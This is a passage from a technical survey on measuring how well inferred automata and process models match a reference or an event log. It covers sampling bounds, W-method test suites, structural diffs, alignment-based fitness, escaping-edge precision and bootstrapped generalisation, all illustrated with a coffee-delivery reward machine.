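Clun and colleagues collected 1,000 useful traces per estimate for their rejection method and give a margin of ±4.08 points at 99% confidence. That figure matches the normal approximation for a true value of 0.5, where the margin is widest. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin of ±5.15 points for the same sample because it holds for any sample size and any true value.

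These margins account only for sampling error. With 100,000 traces, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about half a percentage point, again at 99% confidence. Yet in the study of 82 pairs, changing the stopping probability moved precision by 36 percentage points on average. A narrow confidence interval around a random-walk score can therefore suggest more certainty about the model than is justified.

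A simpler bound applies if a sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of drawing m traces without an error is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This falls to 5% when εm is about 3. So after m traces without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/m, or 0.3% for 1,000 traces.

### Checking equivalence with a sample

Some learning algorithms rely on such error-free samples to decide when to stop. The best known is Angluin's L*, which learns a DFA from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular trace is correct. The second, called an equivalence query, is whether the whole current model is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a trace on which the model fails.

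Few real teachers can answer the second question. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) considers learning the input format of a program whose code is unavailable. The learner can run the program on any string, but it cannot ask whether a model of the program is right. The usual substitute is to test the model on random traces and accept it if none reveals an error. In *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024), for example, the learner treats its model as equal to the target after 10,000 random strings without a counterexample. By the 3/m rule, this check supports only the claim that the two differ on at most 0.03% of strings from the same generator.

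A learner that checks many successive models needs larger samples, because each check is another opportunity for a wrong model to pass by luck. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn reward machines by asking which of two label sequences is better. They prove that the kth check needs at least

(1/ε) · (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

traces, where ε is the error rate that the user tolerates and d is the probability of ending up with a worse model. The term k ln 2 halves the risk at each successive check, so that the risks add up to no more than d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first check needs 369 traces and the tenth needs 993.

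Hsiung and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, including the office. They ran it 100 times per task, and the share of runs that produced a correct machine approached 100% as the number of traces per check increased.

The guarantee holds only for traces from the distribution used in the check. Hsiung and colleagues draw a length from a geometric distribution, with a mean of five in their test set, and then choose the labels uniformly. Suppose a teacher checks the coffee task this way and the learner proposes the seven-state machine from the introduction, which accepts everything that R accepts and also any trace that begins n n n o. Few random traces begin that way, so the machine disagrees with R on only 0.43% of random traces. A check with 100 traces would pass the faulty machine about 65% of the time, and a check with 1,000 traces about 1.4% of the time. But in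 an office where n n n o is the direct route to the desk, an agent taking that route would receive a reward without coffee on every trip.

Like accuracy, the error rate in these guarantees combines false positives and false negatives. Suppose a correct trace has to end at the first delivery. Only 8% of traces from the generator just described are then correct, so a machine that rejects every trace has an error rate of 8%, even though its recall is zero. If correct traces are rarer, such a machine could pass a check with a strict tolerance.

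*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses sampling only as a final check. Its learner looks for a formula that describes which traces are correct. It keeps all the candidate formulas that fit the answers so far, finds a trace on which two of them disagree, and asks the teacher about that trace. If it compares every candidate in a class that contains the right formula, it finds a formula equivalent to the right one. If it compares only some of them, the result may be wrong, so it tests the chosen formula on fresh traces, because it has already discarded every formula that disagrees with the teacher's answers on the old ones. Roy and Huang state that passing this test does not imply exact equivalence.

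### When real frequencies are known

An unequal distribution is a fault only if it is arbitrary. Lo and Khoo attach probabilities to transitions because programs use some parts of a protocol much more often than others, and they want the test traces to reflect that. Clun and colleagues also accept a non-uniform distribution if it represents real knowledge about the application. With such a distribution, precision is the probability that the next trace the model accepts will be correct. Suppose an agent reaches the coffee machine before the office in nine out of ten runs, and each run ends at the first visit to the office. G's precision is then 0.9, whereas a walk with equal label probabilities and p = 1 gives 0.5.

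Usage records are better suited to estimating recall than precision. If R describes what a program does, the records contain no traces that R rejects, so they do not show how much weight a false positive should have. Lo and Khoo take the weights from the probabilities in the inferred model. In the X11 test, this gives a probability of about 1.8% to the false positive B D E, which the reference protocol never produces. That figure is the product of the probabilities of the trace's individual steps, which come from other traces.

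Clun and colleagues suggest a method that requires no assumption about the stopping probability. It calculates precision and recall exactly at each recorded length, then weights the results by how often that length occurs. If half of the recorded runs have five labels and half have ten, the weighted precision of G is 0.77.

Probabilities on both models also make it possible to check whether the inferred model has learned how often each trace occurs. Lo and Khoo use co-emission, the probability that the two models independently generate the same trace. They double it and divide by the sum of each model's co-emission with itself, so identical models score 1. In the X11 test the score was 0.865, although a third of the inferred model's traces were wrong. The score is high because multiplying two probabilities gives most of the weight to common traces, and three short, correct traces account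 for more than nine tenths of the co-emission between the two models.

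## Comparing models by test suites and by structure

Random walks can miss errors that only a few traces reveal. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov therefore use a fixed set of traces that exercises every state and transition of the reference model, and calculate precision, recall and specificity on that set. They also directly compare the states and transitions of the inferred and reference models.

### Building a test suite with the W-method

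The traces come from the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow published in the 1970s for testing software. The tester has a correct model R and a program whose internal states are hidden, and wants a finite list of tests that would reveal any difference between them. Each test joins three pieces:

1. a trace that takes R from its start state to some chosen state;
2. any sequence of at most e + 1 labels, where e is the largest number of extra states that the program might have;
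3. a trace from a set that tells R's states apart, meaning that for any two states, R accepts some trace in the set from one state but not from the other.

The suite contains every combination of the three. Together, these combinations reach each state, try every label there and check that the label led to the right state. The middle part includes longer sequences because a faulty extra state may affect behaviour only after several steps.

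If both models are deterministic and have no redundant states, and H has at most e more states than R, then H agrees with R on every test only if their languages are identical. A software tester has to guess e, but Walkinshaw and Bogdanov can see both models, so they set e to the number of states in H minus the number in R, or to zero if H has fewer.

For the coffee machine R, the empty trace, c and c o reach the three states. The empty trace and o tell the states apart, because only state 2 accepts immediately and o leads to acceptance from state 1 but not from state 0. Neither G nor S has more states than R, so e is 0 and the suite has 17 different tests:

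| Tests | R | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty trace, c, n, c c, c n | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| o, o o, n o | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| c n o | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| c o, c o c, c o o, c o n, c c o, c o c o, c o o o, c o n o | accepts | accepts | accepts |

On this suite, G has a precision of 9/12 (0.75) and S has a recall of 8/9 (0.89), so the suite detects both faults, as guaranteed.

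The guarantee fails if e is too small. The seven-state machine from the introduction, which also accepts any trace that begins n n n o, passes all 17 tests because none of them begins that way. It has four more states than R, so e should be 4. The suite then has 1,417 tests, and the machine wrongly accepts six of them.

### A text editor with mostly negative tests

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov illustrate the scores with a made-up text editor. In the reference model, the user loads a document and can then edit it any number of times, save it or close it. With no document open, the user can load one or exit. The inferred model has one extra state, which it enters at the first edit and never leaves. From then on, it allows only more editing. In both models every state is accepting, so a trace is correct if the model allows each of its steps.

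With e = 1, the suite has 52 tests:

| | Inferred model accepts | Inferred model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference accepts** | 3 | 4 |
| **Reference rejects** | 0 | 45 |

Precision is 3/3, or 1, and recall is 3/7, or 0.43. In all four false negatives, the user edits the document and then saves or closes it, as in "load, edit, edit, close".

Most of the tests are negative because the W-method tries every label in every state. The editor has four states and six labels, and the reference model allows only six of the 24 combinations. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure. The inferred model agrees with the reference on 48 of the 52 tests, an accuracy of 0.92, although it rejects more than half of the positive tests. A model that rejected every test would still have an accuracy of 0.87.

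The balanced classification rate (BCR) corrects for this by averaging recall and specificity, so the correct tests count as much as the wrong ones, even when there are few correct tests. The inferred editor rejects all 45 wrong tests, so its specificity is 1 and its BCR is 0.71. A model that rejects everything has a BCR of 0.5.

The BCR can penalise over-generalisation too lightly. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov took a reference model of a client for CVS, a version control system, and used two miners to infer one model each from random walks through it. One miner looks for the most probable machine given the recorded sequences. The other, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), merges the states whose recorded futures agree most.

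| Miner | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Specificity | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.997 | 0.76 |
| EDSM | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The Markov model ranks first by harmonic mean, but the EDSM model ranks first by BCR. More than half of the tests that the EDSM model accepts are wrong, but its specificity is still 0.89 because the suite contains roughly eight wrong tests for every correct one. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov recommend the BCR if rejecting wrong traces matters as much as accepting correct ones, and precision and recall if the main concern is the language itself. They prefer the Markov model for generating tests of later versions of the software, because its tests would be incomplete but mostly valid.

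### How the inference competitions scored models

Researchers have also run public competitions in which every entrant infers the same hidden models. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes one that used random DFAs with about 64 to 512 states and a two-symbol alphabet. For each problem, entrants received labelled training strings and had to classify 1,800 further strings. The organisers drew these test strings uniformly from all strings outside the training set up to a fixed length, which was 15 for the smallest DFAs.

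A problem counted as solved at 99% accuracy, which allows at most 18 errors of either kind. The server reported only whether an entry had reached the threshold, so entrants could not improve it by repeatedly checking its score. Entrants solved nine of the twelve challenge problems, and EDSM was one of the winning methods.

Accuracy is more meaningful here than in the text editor. The organisers decided by a fair coin flip whether each state was accepting, so a typical DFA accepts about half of all strings, and a model that rejects everything scores about 50%.

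Models of software usually have many more labels and reject nearly every random string. *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*, by Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues, describes STAMINA, a competition designed for such models. The competition used 100 random DFAs of about 50 states each, with 2 to 50 labels and at most 1,500 tests per DFA. The positive tests came from random walks. The organisers made the negative tests by inserting, deleting or replacing about three labels on average in positive sequences, and discarded any that the DFA still accepted.

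STAMINA also used a BCR, but calculated it as the harmonic mean of recall and specificity instead of the ordinary average. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so it would give the inferred text editor 0.60 instead of 0.71, and a model that rejects everything 0 instead of 0.5. A problem counted as solved once the BCR reached 0.99, which requires both recall and specificity to be at least 0.98.

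With the fullest training data, the organisers' baseline, a version of EDSM, averaged 0.99 on DFAs with two labels and 0.81 on those with 50. With an eighth of the data and 50 labels, it averaged 0.50. *STAMINA* (Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues, 2012) reports that many of the entries substantially improved on the state of the art.

A high STAMINA score means a model handles typical walks and near misses well. Near misses are useful because they can expose errors. For example, deleting the c from c o gives o, which exposes G. But a model could still accept wrong traces that look nothing like a correct one, and these tests would rarely reveal it.

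Walkinshaw and Bogdanov made 900 comparisons between random machines and altered copies of them, and found that random walks tended to give higher scores than the W-method, mainly because recall was higher. They attribute this to the walks staying in the easily reached parts of a model. That is plausible, but they did not calculate exact recall, so the experiment doesn't establish which method's estimate was closer to the exact value.

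### Suite size and the weight of each test

The W-method becomes impractical when the inferred model is much larger than the reference, because each extra state multiplies the size of the suite by roughly the number of labels. For the coffee machine R, the suite has 17 tests with no extra states, 52 with one and 157 with two.

Clun and colleagues found that the W-method finished within the two-day limit for only two of the 82 pairs of models from their counting study, compared with 61 for exact counting. The two models in a pair differed by 247 states on average. With a difference that large, the W-method would need about 10¹¹⁹ tests even for the coffee machine, which has only three labels. Clun and colleagues note that miners that learn only from positive examples often produce models with ten times as many states as the reference.

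If both models are available as DFAs, the suite is also unnecessary for checking whether they differ, because the product automaton from the section on exact counting can be used instead. The W-method is more useful in its original setting, where the tester can run H but cannot see its states.

Another objection is that the scores give every test the same weight, although one failed test can represent a few wrong traces or a great many. In the coffee suite, S fails only c n o, and that single test represents all of S's infinitely many false negatives.

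This can put two models in the wrong order. Clun and colleagues made two altered versions of a small reference model, both with false negatives but no false positives. Among traces of at most ten labels, the first version had 11 false negatives and the second had 64. On the W-method's suite, however, the first had a recall of 96% and the second had 98%. The first version had fewer false negatives at every trace length, so no choice of length would justify the suite's ranking.

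The scores also depend on choices that have no effect on the guarantee. In the coffee suite, n o would tell states 0 and 1 apart just as well as o does. Replacing o with n o gives a suite of 20 tests, on which S's recall is 0.73 rather than 0.89. Clun and colleagues similarly note that the Wp-method, a later variant that gives the same guarantee with fewer tests, can produce different scores.

The result also depends on which sequences count as tests. In the text editor's suite, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov leave out any test that is the beginning of a longer one. For example, both models accept load, close, exit, but it does not count as a true positive because longer, incorrect tests begin with it. If every correct beginning counted as a test, the reference would accept 22 and the inferred model 16 of those, so recall would be 0.73 instead of 0.43. The share of failed tests is therefore not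 a reliable measure of how large the error is, although a failed test proves that an error exists and gives an example of it.

### Matching states and transitions

A structural comparison identifies the transitions that the two models share. Bogdanov and Walkinshaw (2009) introduced an algorithm for this in *Computing the Structural Difference between State-Based Models* and developed it in a later paper under the name LTSDiff. Like tools that compare versions of a text file, it lists what is in one model but not the other.

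States usually have no meaningful names, so the algorithm first has to work out which states correspond. It gives each pair, with one state from each model, a similarity score. For deterministic models, the score for states a and b is

sim(a, b) = ½ · Σ (1 + α · sim(a′, b′)) / (M + U).

M is the number of labels that lead out of both states, and U is the number that lead out of only one. The sum runs over the M shared labels, and a′ and b′ are the states each label leads to. Two states therefore score highly if they allow the same labels and those labels lead to similar states. The factor α, which is 0.5 by default, reduces the influence of more distant states. Since the scores depend on each other, the algorithm solves all the equations together. It then does the same for incoming transitions and averages the two results.

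In the text editor's inferred model, the true counterpart of the reference state with a document open allows the same three labels and has an outgoing score of 0.62. The extra state, where only editing is possible, has a score of 0.18.

The algorithm then picks landmarks, which are pairs of states it can match with confidence. By default, a landmark must be in the top half of the scores and score at least 1.4 times as high as any alternative match for the same states. If no pair qualifies, the algorithm starts from the two start states. From there it works outwards along shared labels, repeatedly accepting the highest-scoring pair and discarding pairs that conflict with it. When no pairs remain, it counts transitions of H without a counterpart as added and transitions of R without one as missing.

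Applying these changes to R always gives H, even if the algorithm has matched the wrong states. A bad match only makes the list longer than it needs to be. In the 900 comparisons, the lists were close to the changes that Walkinshaw and Bogdanov had made. Even for the most heavily altered machines, three quarters of the lists scored above 0.95, where 1 means an exact match.

Structural precision is the share of H's transitions that R also has, and structural recall is the share of R's transitions that H also has. The two editor models share five transitions. The inferred model H has two extra transitions and is missing one of R's. Structural precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and structural recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

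### Similar structures with different languages

The inferred model of the text editor rejects correct traces but accepts no wrong ones. Its structural scores are misleading, because structural precision is lower than structural recall, which might suggest that the model accepts too much. The two added transitions lead into and around the state where the user can only keep editing, so they restrict what the user can do.

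The coffee machines show the same problem. The three-state version of G differs from R in one of nine transitions, and so does S, so both have a structural precision and recall of 0.89 even though their errors are opposite. Merging G's two equivalent states also changes its scores, but not its language. The smaller G has six transitions, all with counterparts around R's states 1 and 2. Its structural precision is therefore 1 and its structural recall 0.67, which wrongly suggests that G is too strict.

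Two machines can also have the same language but very different structures. For example, a machine could work like R but also track whether it has seen an even or odd number of n's. It would accept exactly the same traces as R, but with six states and 18 transitions. At most six of these transitions match R's, because n always changes the larger machine's state but never changes R's. Structural precision is therefore at most 0.33 and structural recall at most 0.67.

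Removing redundant states before the comparison solves this problem when the languages are identical, but not when they are only close. The seven-state machine that accepts n n n o has no redundant states. It has all nine of R's transitions plus 12 more, so its structural precision is 0.43, yet it differed from R on fewer than one in 200 of the random traces in the earlier equivalence check.

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov found a similar mismatch in their 900 comparisons. Most structural scores were above 0.8, while language scores ranged from 0 to 1. Removing one transition near the start of a model barely changes its structure but can remove most of its language.

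### When the list of differences is more useful

A list of transitions is more useful than a score to someone who wants to repair a model or improve the miner that produced it. For S, the list has two entries, the missing loop on n in state 1 and the transition that replaced it. These show the reader what to correct, whereas a recall of 0.89 does not.

In the CVS example, the lists showed that the two miners had recovered different parts of the reference model, which suggested combining them. In the reference model, every logout leads to the same state, followed by a single disconnect. The lists also showed that the EDSM model has many separate copies of this ending, because the miner's settings prevented it from merging states with so little recorded behaviour after them. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov suggest a better merging strategy to fix this.

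However, separate copies of the same ending need not change which traces a model accepts, so they may not explain why the EDSM model's precision was only 0.47. A developer could look for the transitions responsible for the low precision by checking which added transitions the wrongly accepted traces pass through.

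## Measuring against a log when no correct model is known

All the methods so far compare H with a reference model R, but an analyst usually has only an event log, with no correct model of the process behind it. Van der Aalst therefore generated 120 artificial logs from known models to test inference tools. For real logs, process miners compare H with the log itself.

### The log, the model and the unknown process

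Process miners judge what a model accepts by three criteria. Fitness, or recall against the log, is the share of recorded behaviour that the model accepts. Precision against the log is the share of the behaviour accepted by the model that the log also contains. Generalisation is the likelihood that the model will accept new traces from the same process. Precision and generalisation tend to conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that precision is higher for models that keep to the recorded behaviour, while generalisation is higher for models that also accept unrecorded behaviour that the process allows.

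*Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2021) distinguishes between the traces in the log, the traces the model accepts, and the traces the system can produce. The system is the real process, so its language is the unknown L(R). A trace that the model accepts but the log lacks is a false positive only if the system cannot produce it, but precision against the log counts it against the model either way.

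A small log from the coffee task shows the effect. It has ten episodes, each of which ended at the first delivery:

| Trace | Episodes |
|---|---|
| c o | 5 |
| n c o | 3 |
| c n o | 2 |

Suppose one model accepts these three traces and n c n o, a correct delivery missing from the log. Another accepts the three traces and n o, which rewards the agent without coffee. Each model accepts four traces, three of them in the log, so both have a precision of 3/4 against the log. Against R, the first model has a precision of 1 and the second 3/4. A model that only repeats the log has a precision of 1 against both the log and R. Precision against the log is therefore lower for the model that correctly learned n c n o than for one that learned nothing new.

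### Fitness from alignments

The simplest measure of fitness is the share of episodes that the model accepts. From here on, R, G and S all stop at their first reward, to match the log. S gives a reward only if the agent goes straight from the coffee machine to the office, so it accepts eight of the ten episodes and its fitness is 0.8.

Alignments also give partial credit for near matches such as c n o. An alignment matches a recorded trace, step by step, with a trace that the model accepts. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) lists the three possible moves. In a synchronous move, the log and the model take the same step. In a log move, only the log takes a step, and in a model move, only the model does. An optimal alignment has the fewest log and model moves. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen developed measures based on alignments in *Replaying History on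 Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*.

For c n o and S, one optimal alignment is:

| Log | c | n | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | c | – | o |

The alignment has one log move, so its cost is 1. To get a score between 0 and 1, the measure divides this cost by the worst-case cost, where nothing matches, and subtracts the result from 1. The worst-case cost is the length of the recorded trace plus the length of the shortest trace the model accepts. The shortest trace S accepts is c o, so the worst-case cost for c n o is 3 + 2 = 5 and the trace's fitness is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Over the whole log, the two episodes of c n o have a total cost of 2 and the worst-case cost is 45, so the log fitness of S is 1 − 2/45, or about 0.96.

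The individual moves can help to locate a fault, but they can also mislead. Another alignment of c n o, also with cost 1, matches the trace with c n c o by using a model move for the extra c. The alignment in the table suggests that the agent took a detour it should not have taken, while this one suggests that it skipped a second visit to the coffee machine. Both explanations are wrong, because the delivery was correct and the fault lies in S.

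Fitness also does not detect over-generalisation, since R, G and a model that accepts everything all have a fitness of 1 on this log. For this reason, *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026), which analyses a hospital log with 884 distinct traces, reports precision alongside fitness.

### Precision from escaping edges

Precision can't be calculated by counting traces if the model has a loop, because the model then accepts infinitely many traces and the log is finite. The most common alternative is to compare the labels that follow each prefix of a recorded trace in the log with the labels that the model allows next. A label that the model allows after a prefix but that never follows it in the log is called an escaping edge.

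The table applies this to R, to G, and to `n*cn*o`, the model that k-tails infers from these traces with k = 1:

| Beginning | Episodes | Next in the log | R and G allow | `n*cn*o` allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 10 | c, n | c, n, o | c, n |
| c | 7 | n, o | c, n, o | n, o |
| n | 3 | c | c, n, o | c, n |
| c n | 2 | o | c, n, o | n, o |
| n c | 3 | o | c, n, o | n, o |

Each row is weighted by its number of episodes. The labels seen in the log add up to (10 × 2) + (7 × 2) + 3 + 2 + 3 = 42. The labels that `n*cn*o` allows add up to 50, so its precision is 42/50, or 0.84. R and G allow three labels in every row, for a total of 75, so both have a precision of 42/75, or 0.56.

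The correct machine therefore gets the same score as one that rewards the agent without coffee, and both have perfect fitness. The stricter model `n*cn*o` scores better than R, although it rejects most correct deliveries. Each of its three escaping edges is an extra n, an uneventful step that the agent could have taken on its way to a correct delivery, so none of them is an error.

The calculation works only for recorded beginnings that the model accepts. Some versions first replace each rejected trace with its best match from an alignment. Others skip the parts that do not fit, so *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) reports the share of the log that the precision figure covers. Without that share, the figure can be misleading, because a model that accepts only c o has a precision of 1 on the coffee log but rejects half the episodes.

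### The accepted trace furthest from the log

An escaping edge counts the same whether it leads to one unrecorded trace or to infinitely many. Chatain, Boltenhagen and Carmona (2019), in *Anti-Alignments*, give an example from banking. In their model, a customer pays by one of three methods and the bank then transfers the money once. The log contains all three variants. Adding a loop around the payment step lets a customer pay five times for a single transfer. They argue that the usual precision measures barely change when this loop is added.

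Their alternative searches for an anti-alignment, which is an accepted trace as far as possible from the log. The distance between two traces is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other, divided by their combined length. The distance from a trace to the log is its distance to the nearest recorded trace. In the banking example, the trace with five payments is four deletions away from a recorded trace. Precision is high if even the furthest accepted trace is close to the log.

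Without a limit on length, every model with a loop accepts traces whose distance is as close to 1 as one likes, so the measure has to limit or discount long traces. With a limit, a SAT solver can do the search, although the problem is NP-complete. For traces of at most five labels, the coffee models compare as follows:

| Model | Escaping-edge precision | A furthest accepted trace | Distance from the log | Accepts wrong traces |
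|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces only | 1 | none outside the log | 0 | no |
| `n*cn*o` | 0.84 | n n n c o | 0.25 | no |
| R | 0.56 | o o o c o | 0.43 | no |
| G | 0.56 | n n n n o | 0.50 | yes |

The anti-alignment distance separates R from G only slightly, and it still ranks R below the two models that are too strict. The limit on trace length affects the distance more than the difference between the machines does. If traces can have up to 20 labels, the distances for the last three rows rise to 0.74, 0.82 and 0.83.

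The trace itself is more useful than the distance. G's furthest trace, n n n n o, is a payment without coffee, which anyone who knows the task would recognise as a mistake. R's furthest trace, o o o c o, is a correct delivery after three visits to the office. A person can distinguish the two cases by looking at the traces, but not from the distance alone. Chatain and colleagues suggest showing such traces to someone responsible for the process and adding the valid ones to the log. Adding o o o c o to the coffee log raises R's escaping-edge precision from 0.56 to 0.66.

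### Audits of the measures

Researchers designed many of these measures before anyone had written down what a precision measure should do. Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, set out five requirements and looked for counterexamples. They found at least one for every measure they examined:

| Requirement | Measures that violate it |
|---|---|
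| The same log and model always give the same score | simple and advanced behavioural appropriateness, escaping edges, negative events |
| If a model accepts the whole log, accepting more traces cannot raise its precision | escaping edges, negative events, projected precision |
| A model that accepts everything has lower precision than any other | advanced behavioural appropriateness |
| Models with the same language have the same precision | simple behavioural appropriateness, escaping edges |
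| Adding accepted traces to the log cannot lower precision | escaping edges, projected precision |

The escaping-edge version in the table uses one optimal alignment per trace, chosen arbitrarily if several tie, as two did for c n o and S. Simple behavioural appropriateness averages the number of steps the model allows at each point in the log, and the advanced version compares which labels sometimes precede or follow each other. The negative-event measure treats a step as impossible if it never follows the same preceding labels anywhere in the log. Projected precision compares the log and the model on small subsets of the labels.

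In one very simple counterexample, Tax and colleagues made two drawings of a model that accepts everything and measured both against a log containing only a b c. Escaping-edge precision was 0.33 for one drawing and 0.52 for the other. A stricter model, in which every trace must start with a, scored 0.44, so whether it ranked above or below the model that accepts everything depended on the drawing. In another example, precision was 0.75 for a log of two short traces and fell to 0.71 when they added one long trace that the model also accepts, because that trace passed through many points with escaping edges. Projected precision fell from 0.6 to 0.5 when they replaced an unlimited loop with at most two repetitions, even though this change only made the model stricter.

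Van der Aalst later extended the list to 21 propositions covering fitness, precision and generalisation. Some have broad support among process miners and others are open to debate. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* checks seven fitness measures, eleven precision measures and three generalisation measures against these propositions.

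Even measures of fitness, the least controversial criterion, have problems. One compares tables of which activity directly follows which. It gives a fitness of 0.72 to a model that accepts every trace in the log, because the model also allows some orders that the log lacks. Another replays the log on a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, and counts missing and leftover tokens, so two diagrams of the same language can receive different scores.

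Alignment-based fitness violates only the proposition that adding a rejected trace to the log should not raise fitness, and that proposition is debatable. If the log contains only c n o, the fitness of S is 0.80. Adding n n n c n o, which S also rejects, raises it to 0.85, because the longer trace has more matching steps and still only one mismatch. Anyone who wants partial credit for nearly correct traces may find this acceptable.

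Removing unrecorded behaviour from the model can lower at least eight of the eleven precision measures. The anti-alignment measure avoids this fault, but adding accepted traces to the log can lower it. All three generalisation measures can fall when a model accepts more traces, even though this cannot make the model less likely to accept the next one. Among the fitness and precision measures, only the eigenvalue ratio from the section on growth rates has no violations.

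Satisfying these requirements does not make log-based precision an estimate of precision against R, because the requirements themselves impose the penalty for correct generalisation. Under the second one in the table, a model that accepts the log and n c n o can never score higher than one that only repeats the log, and another proposition gives the model that repeats the log a precision of exactly 1. The audits show whether a measure compares a model with a log consistently, not whether the log is an adequate substitute for the process.

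### Testing on held-out traces

One way to estimate generalisation is to infer a model from part of the log and test it on the rest. Kloppenburg (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Process Mining Tools*, tested eight configurations of four tools this way on nine software logs. The thesis splits each log into five parts and uses each part once for testing. Two state-machine tools, MINT and PRINS, performed best on logs whose traces had little in common. The process-mining tools were less suitable for incomplete logs because their designers did not intend them to add new behaviour.

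The way of splitting the log affects what the test measures. Every trace in the ten-episode coffee log occurs at least twice. If an analyst holds out one episode at a time, another copy always remains, and a model that only memorises the log passes every test. Holding out all copies of a trace is stricter. With k = 1, k-tails gives these results:

| Held-out trace | Model inferred from the other two traces | Accepts the held-out trace |
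|---|---|---|
| c n o | `n*co` | no |
| n c o | `cn*o` | no |
| c o | one or more c's and n's in any order, then o | yes |

The model that passes also accepts n o. It accepts the missing delivery only because it no longer requires coffee, so its success on the held-out trace comes from over-generalising. Held-out traces estimate recall, and a test of recall alone favours permissive models.

The three models in the table also differ from the `n*cn*o` that k-tails infers from the full log. The evaluation of the 21 propositions rejects cross-validation as a measure of generalisation because it assesses the inference method, not a particular model. An analyst can avoid this problem by collecting new traces after fixing the model. The share of new traces that the model accepts directly estimates how often it will accept future traces, as long as the process stays the same.

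### Breeding new traces from old ones

Polyvyanyy and colleagues use the log to construct a larger sample of what the system might do. They adapt the bootstrap, a statistical technique that draws new samples from an existing one as if it were the whole population. Ordinary resampling would only repeat recorded traces, so they also "breed" new ones. If two traces share a run of k labels, the program joins one trace, up to the end of that run, to what follows the run in the other. It repeats this over many generations, draws many artificial logs from the result, and averages the model's precision and recall against them.

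With k = 1, the coffee traces n c o and c n o can cross at their shared c. Joining n c from the first to n o from the second gives n c n o, the correct delivery missing from the log. But the traces can also cross at their shared n, which joins the first trace's n to the second's final o and gives n o. The artificial logs then contain a payment without coffee, and accepting it raises the estimate for G. With k = 2, the three recorded traces produce nothing new. Choosing k for breeding therefore carries the same two risks as choosing k for k-tails.

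Polyvyanyy and colleagues prove that breeding with k = 1 produces only valid traces when the system's latest label determines its current state. If the log also contains every pair of adjacent labels that the system can produce, breeding can eventually reach every valid trace. The coffee task doesn't meet the first condition, because after an n the agent may or may not have coffee.

To test the method, they took 60 process models from the company Celonis as known systems, generated 100 traces from each, and inferred a model from each log. They report results for twelve:

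| | Average precision over the twelve systems | System with the largest remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Against the log | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Bootstrap estimate | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Against the true system | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The bootstrap estimate was closer to the true value in all twelve cases, but on average it reduced the error by only about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals for precision all rounded to ±0.00, but they describe how much the artificial logs varied, not how far the estimate was from the true value. Recall was 1 for every system, so the experiment does not test how well the method detects under-generalisation.

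Other approaches make different assumptions about behaviour that the log does not contain. *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (2022) looks for patterns in the log that suggest a particular generalisation. If a sequence repeats, the model should probably contain a loop, and if activities occur in different orders, it should probably allow them in any order. In the paper's experiments, existing generalisation measures did not work on logs with more than 280 distinct traces. Karunaratne, Polyvyanyy and Moffat (2024) note that few such measures exist and that tool support is limited.

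### Whether the log has enough traces

A related problem is deciding when to stop collecting traces. According to the project page for Tel Aviv University's *XLOG*, a log is k-complete if no further trace from the system would change the model that k-tails builds. Nobody can check this directly without knowing the system, so the researchers estimate it. *Have we seen enough traces?* (Cohen and Maoz, 2015) extends the idea to Synoptic and a third miner and evaluates it on 24 models.

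Busany and Maoz (2016), in *Behavioral Log Analysis with Statistical Guarantees*, give a rule for when to stop reading a log. They use a version of k-tails in which the set of all runs of k consecutive events fully determines the model. A program reads traces in random order and stops once a set number in a row have contained no new run. To conclude with 99% confidence that the next trace has less than a 5% chance of containing a new run, they require 130 such traces in a row. This is cautious for a single test, because if the chance were really 5%, even 90 such traces in a row would have a probability below 1%.

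However, the program starts counting again after every new run, so it has many chances to stop too early. Busany and Maoz tested the rule on 25,000 traces from each of four software models. At the 99% level, it met the 5% target every time. At the 85% level, which requires only 40 traces in a row, the success rates for the four models were 90%, 96%, 54% and 31%. They conclude that the 85% level may not be conservative enough. The repeated restarts are a likely reason.

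Some systems need far more traces than anyone is likely to collect. For Java's `DatagramSocket` class with k = 3, about two thirds of the traces still contained a new run when the program read them, and the rule never stopped before the end of the log.

*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses the Chao1 estimator from ecology, which predicts the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. According to the paper, a small sample may contain no species seen exactly once and so wrongly appear complete. In the coffee log, for example, each of the three traces occurs at least twice, so the estimator predicts no others, although infinitely many correct deliveries are missing.

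A log can also be complete in this sense while the inferred model is wrong. For example, a miner that uses only pairs of adjacent labels accepts n o, as Synoptic's coarse graph did. More correct traces never remove the pairs that allow it, so the model's language still includes the mistake when it stops changing. The stopping rule then correctly predicts that more traces are unlikely to change the model.

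### What positive traces leave undecided

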